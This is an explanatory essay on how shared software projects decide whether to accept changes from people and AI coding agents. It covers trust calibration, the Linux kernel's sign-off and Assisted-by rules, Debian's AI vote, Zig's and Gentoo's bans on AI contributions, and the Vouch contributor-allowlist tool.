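# How to structure trust in projects that people and AI agents edit together

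## How shared projects decide which changes to accept

A shared artifact is a file or set of files that several contributors change, such as a program's code, a company handbook, an app's design file or a coauthored research paper. Until recently, nearly all contributors were people, helped by simple bots that did chores such as updating version numbers. Since 2025, a large number of changes have come from coding agents, AI systems that edit files, run commands and submit changes with limited human direction. A project that takes work from both people and agents needs a rule, written or not, for deciding whose changes to accept and on what evidence.

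Open-source projects publish their code and often let outsiders propose changes to it. They met this problem early and argued about it in public, so most of the evidence comes from open-source software in 2025 and 2026. A bank's private codebase or a group of historians writing a book together may work quite differently, so the findings may not fully apply to them.

### One change, from proposal to merge

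Suppose a calendar program drops 29 February from its monthly totals, and a user wants to fix it. The program's files and the history of their changes are kept in a repository. As an outsider, the user cannot change the shared version but can make a separate copy, called a fork, and work there. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, notes in its help page *Pull requests* that people can change their own forks without the original project's permission. In small teams and companies, members more often have write access to one shared repository, and each works on a branch, a parallel line of development inside it.

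The user corrects the faulty function and saves the edit as a commit, a recorded step with a short message. The user then opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that must be reviewed before it enters the shared version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a pull request brings together the description and discussion, the commits, the results of automated checks, and the diff, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes.

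The automated checks usually finish before anyone reviews the change. Continuous integration means automatically running builds and tests on each proposed change. A build turns the source code into a working program. A test runs part of that program on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. For the calendar, a test might check that the program gives February 2028 29 days. Passing the tests is limited evidence that a change works, because they cover only the cases someone thought to include.

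Next, people read the diff. Reviewers can comment, approve the change, or request more work, as GitHub's *Pull request reviews* describes. The author responds with more commits. Finally, a maintainer, who has authority to accept or refuse changes to the project, either closes the request or merges it into the shared version. Many projects set their repository to block merging until the change has the required approvals and passes the required checks. After the merge, everyone who uses the shared version gets the fix, including any mistakes in it.

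A coding agent can follow the same path. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a case in which GitHub Copilot, a widely used agent, receives an issue (a written report of a problem), writes a patch and opens a pull request with a detailed description. After a human reviewer comments, the agent makes a follow-up commit and replies. Part of the difficulty is that the procedure would look the same if the contributor were a human newcomer.

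Other kinds of shared work use looser versions of these practices. According to Google's help pages, suggestions in Google Docs appear in a new color and leave the original text unchanged until the document's owner accepts or rejects them. The version history serves the same purpose as a repository's record, and Manhattan College's *Get on the Same Page* (2017) describes how a team can name a version to mark it as final. It also recommends a button that accepts every suggestion at once, so people don't have to review each punctuation mark. Figma, a design tool, lets teams on its larger plans branch a design file, ask a colleague to review the branch, and merge it. For co-written papers, Overleaf's *Reviewing and reviewers* describes a role that lets people comment and make tracked changes but not edit the text directly.

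Shared documents differ from software projects in two important ways. People with edit access to a document usually change the shared version straight away, so any review happens afterwards. Documents also have no good counterpart to continuous integration. A spelling checker can run on a paragraph, but no test fails when the paragraph becomes false.

### What it means to trust a contributor

A maintainer cannot verify everything about a change, so the decision to accept it depends partly on trust. The diff shows what the author did, but it reveals much less about what the author overlooked.

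Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) reviewed research on how people work with machines and with each other. It defined trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or an automated system will help someone reach their goals when that someone is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behavior that may follow from trust, but people can have one without the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because engaging it takes too long, and a tired maintainer may merge a change they don't much trust.

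Trust also differs from trustworthiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treats trust as an attitude and trustworthiness as a property of whoever is trusted. Maintainers can trust a popular contributor who is careless, or leave a stranger's perfect fix unread for months. The entry adds that trust is usually a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. A maintainer might readily accept someone's translations but closely examine their changes to the encryption code.

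Many philosophers would hesitate to use the word "trust" for software. On Annette Baier's account, which the entry sets out, people we trust can betray us, whereas an alarm clock we merely rely on can only disappoint us. If Baier is right, a project's maintainers rely on a coding agent, and the only one they might trust is the person who sent it. Lee and See's broader definition is more useful for deciding what to merge, but Baier's distinction matters when a change has broken something and maintainers want somebody to answer for it.

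Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the trusted system can do. They illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew left a malfunctioning navigation system alone for 24 hours while the ship drifted off course, until it ran aground. They illustrate distrust with operators in some paper mills, who rejected automatic controllers and undermined the benefits of having them. In a software project, maintainers overtrust when they merge a faulty change after a glance, and distrust when they reject a good fix or spend an evening reviewing a change that needed five minutes.

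For a project, calibrated trust means relying on a contributor as much as their reliability on the task warrants. More trust is not better in itself. The philosopher Onora O'Neill makes a similar point about public life in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, where she thinks people should aim to place and refuse trust intelligently, after judging competence, honesty and reliability. Lee and See also describe how finely trust discriminates. It has high resolution when it reflects small differences in capability, and high specificity when it varies between functions and responds to changes in performance over time. By that standard, the trust of a maintainer who welcomes or refuses all AI-assisted changes has poor resolution, even if its average level is right.

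Review and trust can partly replace each other. A maintainer who could trace every consequence of a change would not need to trust its author, and Lee and See observe that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. So when the number of changes rises but reviewers have no more time to read them, a project has to let the queue grow, reject more changes without reading them, or rely more on its contributors.

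### Effort and reputation as signals

Before AI agents, maintainers could judge how much to trust a change from two things they could easily see: the effort that went into it and the record of the person who sent it.

GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how newcomers to projects run on mailing lists had to subscribe, read for a while, learn the local customs, format a patch correctly and explain why it mattered. According to GitHub, this didn't guarantee good code, but it "filtered for engagement". It also kept out some people who presumably had something to offer. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto describes the same filter in a text reproduced in the forum post *Vouch GitHub Action to handle AI slop and low-quality comments and PRs*. Hashimoto writes that for more than 20 years, the work of understanding a codebase and preparing a change was enough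 to hold back most low-quality contributions to his projects.

The effort of making a change also taught contributors how the code worked. Alenezi (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration and the Transformation of Software Engineering Work*, revives the computer scientist Peter Naur's argument that a software project's lasting asset is the understanding its builders share, more than the text of the program. Someone who had struggled through the calendar code to fix how it handled February could repair it next time. When a project merges a change nobody understood, it gets the fix but no one learns how to maintain the code.

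The signal worked because polish was hard to produce for people who did not understand the code. In a made-up example, 100 pull requests arrive, half of them from people who understand the project. Of those 50, 45 look polished. Of the other 50, only 5 do. A maintainer who sees a polished change can be 90% confident that its author understood it (45 out of 50). If everyone then gets a tool that produces polish on demand, and 45 changes in the second group look polished too, the maintainer's confidence should fall to 50% (45 out of 90), the same as before opening the diff. Such a tool also brings in people who would once have given up. If the second group triples to 150 and 135 of its changes look polished, the figure drops to 25% (45 out of 180).

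Abigail Cabunoc Mayes, writing for GitHub, lists clean code, fast turnaround, and the ability to handle complexity as clues that have lost value. Each used to suggest that someone had put time into understanding the codebase, but AI can now help a user generate all of them in seconds.

A contributor's record is a somewhat more reliable guide, since a person who has fixed their own mistakes for ten years will probably fix the next one. But past work predicts future work only if the same source produces both. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) points out that three popular agents, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor, and Anthropic's Claude Code, open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them. Such an account's history may mix changes its owner wrote by hand with changes from several models, each with its own weaknesses, but an outsider sees only one name. A long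 list of merged changes has also become easier to build up.

AI has reduced the effort of writing a change more than the effort of reviewing one. In March 2026, the maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing policies on cloud systems, wrote on the blog of CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, that 20 pull requests had arrived within 15 minutes. Somebody still had to read each one, understand it, judge whether it was correct and secure, consider who would maintain it, and usually write back. The maintainers concluded that review does not scale the way output does. This is true of human attention but slightly overstated for review as a whole, because maintainers can use AI too.

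### How much of the work now involves agents

Miguel de Icaza (2026) gives an unusually full account of receiving AI contributions as a maintainer in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*. SwiftTerm is a seven-year-old open-source library for building terminal emulators, the windows where people type commands. In November 2026, de Icaza estimated that about 80% of the pull requests it receives involve AI in some way.

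The first AI-written patches de Icaza saw, mostly while browsing other people's forks, were not worth merging because they covered up symptoms and left the underlying bugs in place. Someone had run an agent on all of the project's open issues but never submitted the results. Over roughly the last year, the fixes began to land "in the right ballpark". Users who would once have filed a complaint now send a detailed pull request, and de Icaza is grateful because each one shows that a real person hit a real problem. A maintainer who had formed a fixed opinion of AI contributions from the early patches would have badly misjudged the later ones.

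De Icaza also describes a less welcome type, the "Promptsplainer", who relies on a chatbot's answer to argue with experienced maintainers. Promptsplainers paste the maintainers' review comments back into the chat and submit whatever it produces, and even a few such encounters do damage.

De Icaza's experience qualifies Kyverno's on how much work review takes. Before reading a patch line by line, de Icaza runs AI review tools from Anthropic and OpenAI on it, and reports that they routinely find architectural flaws and side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. So part of review now takes less work, at least for a maintainer willing to pay for good models. De Icaza still decides whether the library should have the change at all, and concedes that a handful of overstretched maintainers on a large project may not be able to work this way.

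This is one maintainer's estimate for one library. The broadest count comes from AIDev, a dataset that Li and colleagues assembled from GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents across 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, reported 456,535 from a smaller collection, and people cite both totals. Much of the research on agents' contributions uses AIDev, so its peculiarities are worth knowing.

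- It finds agents by the marks they leave. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists these as dedicated bot accounts, labels that the agents' platforms attach, and commit metadata. A change that someone generated with AI and submitted without any such mark is missing.
- Most detailed studies use a curated subset of 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, the bookmarks by which GitHub users show interest in a project. Codex produced 21,799 of them and Claude Code only 459, so an average over "agents" is largely an average over Codex.
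- A few repositories can dominate. When *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) filtered the subset for its own purposes, a single repository supplied 39.3% of the 19,403 pull requests that remained.
- It ends in the summer of 2025, before most of the improvement that de Icaza describes.

*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* found that 39.7% of the pull requests in the subset drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 24.2% drew a formal review. Someone may still have read the rest. When an agent works through a developer's account, that developer may have studied the change closely and merged it without commenting, and the public record would look the same as if they had not read it.

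### Five places to put trust

Effort and reputation have become weaker grounds for accepting a change, so people who run shared projects have proposed others. The proposals fall into five broad views, and many projects combine them.

- A named person should answer for every change, whatever tools they used to make it.
- A project should choose whom it accepts work from, and take changes only from people it knows or people whom its members vouch for.
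- Automated checks should decide, whoever or whatever wrote the change.
- A project should limit in advance what each agent can read, alter and merge, so that a bad change can do little harm.
- Every change should carry its provenance, the record of who or what made it, with which tools and instructions.

Protecting reviewers' time can conflict with accepting useful fixes. De Icaza offered the game engine Godot a small, production-tested fix and disclosed the use of AI, and the project rejected it under its AI rules. De Icaza sympathizes with Godot's wish to protect its volunteer reviewers, but thinks that rules about how people write code punish people who disclose their use of AI and leave good fixes in private copies. De Icaza thinks projects should instead consider whether a person understands the change and can discuss it. A supporter of strict rules could reply that maintainers have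 no easy way to tell who understands a change, which was the original problem.

Some of the disagreement is about facts. If reviewers miss many of the errors that agents make, a person's approval is less reliable, and tests and access limits matter more. If agents' code causes more trouble than human code after the merge, passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem. Judging changes one at a time may also not be enough. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) argues that a fault can pass between changes in contention, meaning changes that are open at the same time and modify a common file. It also argues that the fault can survive repair of the original through incorporation, when another change builds the fault into its own content. Since most of these methods were developed mainly for code, it is unclear how many would help people editing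 a report or writing a paper, who have no tests to run.

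## The view that a named person must answer for every change

On this view, contributors may use any tools, as long as a person puts their name to each change and answers for it afterwards. Projects that already relied on contributors' names and reputations needed few adjustments to adopt it, and most projects with written rules on AI now include some version of it.

### Why a tool can't stand in for a person

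Part of the case is legal. Contributors to an open-source project have to confirm that they have the right to submit their code, and a program cannot make such a binding statement. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states: "Only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin". Kernel contributors use this certificate to confirm their right to submit a change.

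The rest of the case is practical. Kubernetes is an open-source system for running software across many machines. Its policy, described in *Open source maintainership in the age of AI*, bars contributors from listing an AI as coauthor, because when something breaks the project needs "a human who understands why and can fix it". Maintainers also close a pull request if its author cannot personally explain the parts that AI helped write.

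Agents can explain and repair code, so the claim that a tool can do neither is out of date if taken literally. Under the kernel's instructions, an AI assistant that finds a bug should also write the fix, since it nearly always can. The better version of the argument is that nobody can hold an agent to its explanation months later, when a user reports a crash. Maintainers can email a person, ask for a repair, and stop taking that person's work if no repair comes.

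### What a Signed-off-by line asserts

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, adopted the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) in 2004, while the company SCO was claiming in court that Linux contained code it owned. A contributor accepts the certificate by ending a commit message with "Signed-off-by", a name and an email address. That line, the sign-off, certifies one of three things:

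- The contributor wrote the change, in whole or in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's license.
- The contributor based it on earlier work whose license, to the best of their knowledge, allows this.
- The contributor received it from someone who certified the same, and has not modified it.

The contributor also agrees that the record is public and permanent.

Signing off on a kernel patch does not certify its quality, so a person could truthfully sign off on a patch that crashes the machines it runs on. The duty to answer for how the code behaves comes from the kernel's other rules and from custom.

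Long before agents existed, kernel maintainers were signing for code they had not written. Contributors send their patches by email, and each maintainer who passes one along adds another sign-off. Christian Brauner's patch *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), for example, carries his sign-off, the names of three reviewers, and then the sign-off of Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation.

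### The kernel's rules for AI-assisted patches

Linux kernel maintainers agreed at their 2025 summit that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). They also agreed that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting rules shipped with Linux 7.0 in spring 2026.

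The Linux kernel's rules forbid an AI agent from adding a Signed-off-by line. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's license, add their own sign-off, and take full responsibility for the contribution. Under the Linux 7.0 version of *AI Coding Assistants*, the submitter also added an Assisted-by line naming the agent, the model version and any specialized analysis tools, but not everyday tools such as editors and compilers.

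A commit message for the calendar fix, written to those rules by an invented contributor, would look like this:

```
calendar: count 29 February in monthly totals

month_total() assumes that February has 28 days, so entries
dated 29 February never reach the total. Take the length of
the month from days_in_month(), which handles leap years.

Fixes: 3f2a9c81d04e ("calendar: add monthly totals")
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus sparse
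Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Tom Berg <tom@example.org>
```

The Fixes line points to the commit that introduced the bug. Ruiz used Claude to help write the patch and Sparse, a program that looks for certain mistakes in C code, to check it. Berg, the maintainer, accepted the patch. If the totals are still wrong afterward, users can write to Ruiz or Berg.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* adds that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work "without detailed review". When an AI assistant finds a bug, the current rules forbid it to send anything itself. They also require an attempt at a reproducer (a small program that triggers the bug), a fix, a test of the fix, and a plain statement of anything that could not be tested.

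Brauner's July patch shortened the Assisted-by line to "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model), on the grounds that naming models gave their makers free advertising and gave reviewers little useful information. Others wanted to remove the line altogether. In a thread that includes a message from Jori Koolstra (2026), Jeff Layton complained that not everyone followed the rule, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, replied that the project should get people to follow it. It was also unclear what counted as assistance. Another participant asked whether the line should cover someone who explored designs with a model and then wrote the patch by hand. Corbet (2026) noted that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches.

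In October 2026 the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement for an Assisted-by tag. By then only about 10% of patches in that development cycle carried the tag, according to LinuxStans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026), and Kroah-Hartman had come to support removing it, as Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports. The current documentation has no Assisted-by section. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, but the suggested place to say so is now the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, rather than the commit message. The human sign-off and the duty to take full responsibility did not change.

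### Torvalds's argument that AI is just another tool

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say over the kernel, has defended this arrangement bluntly. "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use", he wrote to a kernel mailing list in July 2026, in a message that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The thinking is that if the kernel doesn't have special rules for people who use a particular editor, it doesn't need them for people who use a model, but it does need contributors to know what their code does.

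Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, had pressed for the documentation to address slop, meaning careless AI output sent in bulk. Stoakes argued that calling LLMs just another tool amounts to saying that the kernel is immune to the harm they do elsewhere. Torvalds (2026) replied in January that "the documentation is for good actors, and pretending anything else is pointless posturing," since people who send slop will not label it.

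Torvalds is probably right about labels, but the comparison between AI and other tools is weaker than it looks. In October he joked that a project suspicious of AI should ban compilers too, and make people write in assembler. But developers submit an agent's output for review, whereas with a compiler they submit the source code, which a person wrote and other people can read, and which the compiler translates the same way each time.

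A closer parallel is Coccinelle, a program that rewrites C code according to a script. Kernel developers have long submitted its output as patches. Reviewers can read the script and work out what it will do to every file, but they can learn much less from a prompt about what a model did.

### Debian's vote

Debian is a volunteer-run operating system that combines the Linux kernel with thousands of other programs. Its developers settle contested policy by general resolution, a vote of the whole membership, and in August 2026 they held one on AI. The ballot in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) had eight proposals and "none of the above". Voters ranked the options, so one person could support several.

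| Proposal | Main effect | Ranked above "none of the above" | Ranked below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No LLM contributions | Ban, written into Debian's Social Contract | 144 | 257 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Permit; contributors should disclose significant use | 267 | 139 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Discourage all use; AI-written messages break the code of conduct | 176 | 230 |
| 4. Accept for Debian-specific work | Permit; contributors should mark AI-assisted work | 259 | 146 |
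| 5. Responsible use | Neither endorse nor prohibit; encourage disclosure | 281 | 126 |
| 6. A cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid AI; leave the choice to them | 276 | 133 |
| 7. Debian is created by humans | Ban AI output, but allow AI for research and criticism | 213 | 192 |
| 8. Avoid LLMs for the climate's sake | Condemn LLM use, without a ban | 225 | 176 |

Proposal 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", won by beating every other option in head-to-head comparisons. Under it, contributors must meet the same standards whatever tools they use, and should understand, review and test AI-assisted output before submitting it. Anyone planning a mass automated change should seek consensus first, and a person must oversee the process and remain accountable for it. The proposal places responsibility for every contribution on "the contributor who submits it".

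The winning proposal's closest contest was with proposal 2, which it beat by 203 votes to 148. Both make the contributor fully responsible, and the clearest difference is that proposal 2 said people should disclose significant AI use. Debian's developers thus kept a person accountable but made labelling AI use optional, as the kernel's maintainers did two months later. Under the European Union's rules, a person's editorial responsibility can similarly replace an AI label on some published text.

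The ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have amended the Social Contract, Debian's founding statement of its commitments, but it did not get even a simple majority. Still, more voters than not preferred proposal 7, with its ban on AI output, to no resolution, so the vote was hardly an endorsement of AI. Andreas Tille seconded both the conditional permission and the climate statement. The two positions can be consistent, since a person can think that a practice does harm and still not want to police it.

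### What a signature leaves open on copyright

Proposal 5 takes no position on whether copyright covers AI output or whether that output derives from the copyrighted works used to train the model. It tells contributors to avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify", which is hard to do when the legal status of nearly all AI output is in dispute. Supporters of the ban had the better argument on this narrow point. They had argued that Debian rejects human-written work with unclear copyright, and asked why a model's output should get an exception.

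The DCO has the same difficulty. Someone who signs off on a function that an agent wrote certifies the right to submit it, but can't know whether the model reproduced it from a program with an incompatible license. Defenders can answer that the DCO never required certainty. People also unknowingly reproduce code they once read, and for earlier work the certificate requires only the best of the signer's knowledge. This defends the signer's honesty but does less to protect the project, since a programmer usually has some idea where a borrowed passage came from and an agent's user may have none.

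Dropping the labels may also create a licensing problem. LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) argues that unlabeled AI code will make the kernel's license, the GPL, unenforceable, because US copyright guidance requires applicants to say which parts of a work AI generated. The GPL obliges anyone who distributes a modified kernel to share the source. The argument goes too far, because a company that distributed the kernel without sharing its source would also be using decades of code that people wrote and still hold copyright in. The worry is more reasonable for new files that an agent wrote almost alone.

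### How common the view is

Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, looked for AI rules in 1,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub and found them in 118. Of those policies, 78% allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage them. At least for popular projects with written rules, these figures don't fit the claim in Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) that most open-source projects have banned or heavily curtailed such contributions.

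The most common requirement is a human in the loop, which 74% of the policies include, while 51% require disclosure. The disclosure figure may be a little high, because Hora and Robbes list the app framework Electron among projects that require it, but the passage they quote only encourages it. "Human in the loop" also covers very different demands. The component workshop Storybook requires a real person behind every pull request. The terminal program Ghostty turns away anyone who can't explain their changes without AI's help.

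LLVM, a large collection of compiler tools, and Fedora, another Linux-based operating system, hold the contributor accountable. LLVM's policy requires people to read and review what a model wrote before asking anyone else to review it. Fedora's requires them to disclose when a significant part of a contribution came unchanged from a tool. Kubernetes also asks contributors to disclose AI use in a sentence in the pull request, but it forbids Assisted-by lines because they attribute work to an AI. The kernel's developers also started from the principle that the contributor is accountable, but they required Assisted-by lines for several months.

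### Can people answer for code they didn't write?

Suppose a contributor has ten hours a week. Working by hand, they finish two patches and know both thoroughly. With an agent they send 30, which leaves at most 20 minutes to review each. The sign-off is the same either way, so a maintainer can't tell from it whether the contributor spent five hours on a patch or 20 minutes. In a July discussion of the Assisted-by line that David Hildenbrand (2026) took part in, one participant half-seriously proposed a label for patches where the model did everything and "I have no clue what any in here does".

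Defenders reply that answering for code has never required writing it, since maintainers answer for every stranger's patch they pass on. In their view, the person needs to be able to answer questions about the code. The kernel's guidelines let maintainers ask for a fuller explanation or extra tests, or put the patch at the back of the queue. Writing code by hand doesn't guarantee that someone can explain it either. LinuxStans describes how Torvalds used LLM tools to make sense of a bug report in kernel code too obscure to follow. A test program confirmed the bug and exposed three more, all of which had been there since 2013.

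This is a good reply for experienced people. Torvalds could judge whether the model's account of the code was plausible, and he had a test to check it against. A newcomer may have neither advantage, and can let a chatbot answer the maintainer's questions, as de Icaza's "Promptsplainers" do. Kubernetes forbids this, but it can't enforce the rule unless reviewers notice. Supporters of a ban at Debian also argued that, in the longer term, newcomers who depend on LLMs don't learn how Debian's packages work, so they can't take over when an experienced developer burns out.

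### Does responsibility prevent errors or only assign blame?

A signature deters carelessness only if the signer has something to lose. A developer with ten years of accepted patches does, and so does an employee whose manager can see the mistake (Amazon reportedly has senior engineers sign off on some AI-assisted changes). Someone sending a first patch under an unfamiliar name loses very little if the patch is bad. Torvalds's own argument about labels applies here, because a person who won't admit to sending slop will readily sign it.

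There is little evidence on whether sign-offs deter bad work, and most of it comes from complaints. After the January argument, Stoakes, posting as ljs on the kernel developers' social network, wrote that the AI abuse they had feared was now happening, and linked to an example that one commenter took to be the work of an agent. The kernel's instructions for AI assistants include the remark that maintainers "currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes". The kernel requires a human sign-off on every patch, and this clearly hasn't kept bad work out of the queue. Sign-offs may still have some effect, since nobody knows how much worse things would be without them.

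Laurent Pinchart, who opposed dropping the Assisted-by line without a replacement, gave the best defense of rules that some people will break. As LinuxStans reports it, he argued that honest contributors learn from a policy what the project expects, and that the kernel has always had people who cheat and has always rejected their work. A rule about responsibility also saves maintainers time on bad patches. They don't have to prove that a machine wrote a patch or find every bug in it, because they can refuse it if the submitter can't explain it. Assigning blame is also useful because somebody has to repair the damage.

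Still, this helps only after the maintainer has opened the patch and questioned its author, and the kernel's 7.3 cycle alone brought nearly 800 first-time contributors. At the October summit, Torvalds said the real trouble was the growing number of patches from people who know neither the kernel nor how to use the tools. He advised giving such patches low priority and making it harder for newcomers to contribute.

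## The view that projects should choose whom they accept work from

Some projects go much further than Torvalds's advice to make it harder for newcomers to contribute, and decide whose work to review before they look at it. They reason that the main benefit of reviewing a stranger's patch is developing a future contributor. Helping someone through a first patch often takes more effort than the patch justifies, but that person may come back and do years of good work. So trust should attach to people and their history with the project more than to single changes.

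Reviewers already base their initial trust in a pull request partly on the person behind it, even when AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of reviewers, found that for human work they relied mainly on the author's track record, experience and familiarity with that part of the code. For AI-written work, they looked for an expert writing the prompt, a small change and somebody accountable. Eighty-two respondents said familiarity with the code mattered only for human work, and 19 said it mattered only for AI work.

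### Contributor poker

The developers of the Zig programming language ban all contributions made with AI. Loris Cro (2026) explains why in *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, writing on behalf of the foundation that runs the project.

Successful projects eventually receive more pull requests than they can process. Zig's developers still help newcomers get imperfect patches accepted, rather than taking only those that need no further work, even though a maintainer could often make the change faster alone. They do this because contributors bring most of their value later, once they know the code and the team trusts them. Cro calls this approach "contributor poker" because in poker "you play the person, not the cards". One contributor who justified the effort is Frank Denis, whose work on Zig's cryptography library Cro wouldn't know how to put a value on.

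A hypothetical example shows how coaching a newcomer through a flawed patch can be a better use of maintainers' time than reviewing a correct one. Suppose any first patch saves the maintainers an hour of writing. Coaching a newcomer through one takes five hours, and one newcomer in ten stays and later does 100 hours' worth of work. On average, the project gets back 11 hours for those five, or 2.2 for each hour of review. Now suppose someone sends a perfect patch that a model wrote. It takes only an hour to review, but just one in 200 such people becomes a skilled contributor who does the same 100 hours of work. The project gets back an average of 1.5 hours for each hour of review.

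Simon Willison (2026) called Cro's post the best case he had seen for a blanket ban, and added that if a model wrote most of a patch, maintainers might as well run their own model on the problem.

The argument depends heavily on the one-in-200 figure. If people who use AI stayed as often as other newcomers, their clean patches would make them a much better bet, at 11 hours for each one who stayed. As evidence that they don't, Cro cites Zig's experience of receiving patches that wouldn't compile, first pull requests of 10,000 lines, and plausible work from people who turned out to be passing reviewers' questions to a chatbot. Cro accepts that this is misuse of the tool and that a good contributor could use AI. But Zig has many other applicants who don't carry the risk, so Cro considers it irrational to bet on those who do. A small project that gets three outside patches a year doesn't have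 that choice, and Zig may have less choice as more programmers start using AI.

Many people objected that nobody can tell whether a model wrote a patch. Cro replies that this misses the point, because a project, like a gambler, needs good odds rather than certainty. If half of 100 newcomers use AI and the ban persuades 30 of those 50 to stay away, the share who work unaided rises from 50% to 71%. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, also thinks that detection is easier than people suppose. In remarks quoted by Willison, he admits that the team surely missed some AI-assisted patches, but says the rest were as noticeable as a smoker walking into a room of nonsmokers.

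This is a sound answer to the claim that an imperfect ban is useless. It is a weaker answer to de Icaza's complaint that such rules punish people who disclose their use of AI, because the 30 who stay away are probably the honest ones.

Zig's rules have also expanded since Cro wrote. By July, its *Code of Conduct* banned contributors from using a model to fix spelling, brainstorm or find bugs, and from discussing chatbots at all in the project's spaces. The rule on finding bugs is hard to justify by contributor poker alone, since a report of a real bug is useful no matter who sends it.

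The game engine Godot has a similar aim and somewhat looser rules. The policy announced in Godot (2026) allows AI to help with small chores such as completing a line, but not to write substantial pieces of code. Its maintainers find review tedious, and say the reward is teaching someone who may one day review patches too. They find it hard to justify giving up free time when their feedback goes to a machine.

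### Gentoo's three grounds

Gentoo, another Linux-based operating system, banned AI-assisted contributions in April 2024, two years before Cro's post. Its council's reasons, recorded in *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024), concern the tools more than the people.

- On copyright, AI output might infringe somebody's rights, and might also weaken Gentoo's own claims and the licenses that depend on them.
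- On quality, models produce plausible nonsense, which reviewers and users then have to find.
- On ethics, the council objected to AI companies' use of copyrighted work in training, to their consumption of energy and water, to the harm done to workers and services, and to the help that models give spammers and scammers.

In March 2024, before the vote, Gentoo developer Robin Johnson challenged the quality concern. Johnson thought models could probably already write Gentoo's package scripts with fewer rule violations than most contributors, especially with automatic checkers to correct them. Models have improved a lot since then, and the council lets anyone ask it to reconsider if a tool appears that raises none of the three concerns. But better models don't settle the copyright question, and they don't answer Cro's argument, which already assumes that the patch might be perfect.

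Gentoo's ban covers only contributions to Gentoo itself. The project still packages programs whose own developers use AI, so its users run a lot of AI-assisted code.

### What Zig gave up in the Bun case

Critics of Zig's ban point to Bun, a program for running JavaScript and probably the best-known software written in Zig. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. Bun's team kept its own fork of the Zig compiler, which turns Zig code into working software, and in April 2026 announced that the fork compiled Bun four times faster. The team said that because of the ban, it had no plans to offer the work to Zig, which looks like a large loss for Zig.

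According to *Bun's Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*, a Zig core contributor replied that Zig would have refused the changes whether a person or an AI wrote them. Part of the speedup came from analyzing different pieces of a program in parallel. Zig's developers had long planned to do that, but to do it safely, they first had to change the language so that the order of analysis could not affect the result. Bun's fork lacked those changes, and the contributor expected it to fail at random on correct programs. The rest of the speedup came from splitting up the work of LLVM, which the compiler relied on, so LLVM's own speed still limited the gain. Zig's newer built-in method had already cut a build of the compiler from about two minutes to 31 seconds, and rebuilds after small edits took under 0.4 seconds.

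So Bun's fork is poor evidence that the ban made Zig miss out on a good patch. De Icaza's small, production-tested fix, which Godot turned away, is better evidence that such rules can keep out good work. The ban may also have hurt Zig by driving Bun away, since Bun has moved to Rust. *Anthropic's Bun Rust rewrite merged at speed of AI* notes that Zig's policy was at odds with how the Bun team works, since its founder, Jarred Sumner, said they hadn't typed code themselves for months. But the reason Sumner gave for the move was worry about crashes, and Willison quotes him as saying he doesn't blame Zig for them.

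### How Vouch works

Zig's developers choose contributors by how they work. Mitchell Hashimoto's tool, Vouch, lets a project choose them by name. Hashimoto released it in February 2026 and uses it for Ghostty, the terminal program. As Hashimoto's *Vouch* (2026) describes it, each project keeps a text file of usernames. A file for the calendar project might look like this:

```
# People the calendar project has decided about
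github:ana-ruiz
-github:patch-rush sent 14 untested patches in one day
github:wei-lin
```

Ruiz and Lin are vouched for. The minus sign means the maintainers have denounced patch-rush, for the reason given after the name. Everyone else is unknown. When someone opens a pull request, Vouch looks up their name and can automatically close the request if they are unknown or denounced. Bots and people who already have write access pass without a check. A project can also choose to block only people it has denounced.

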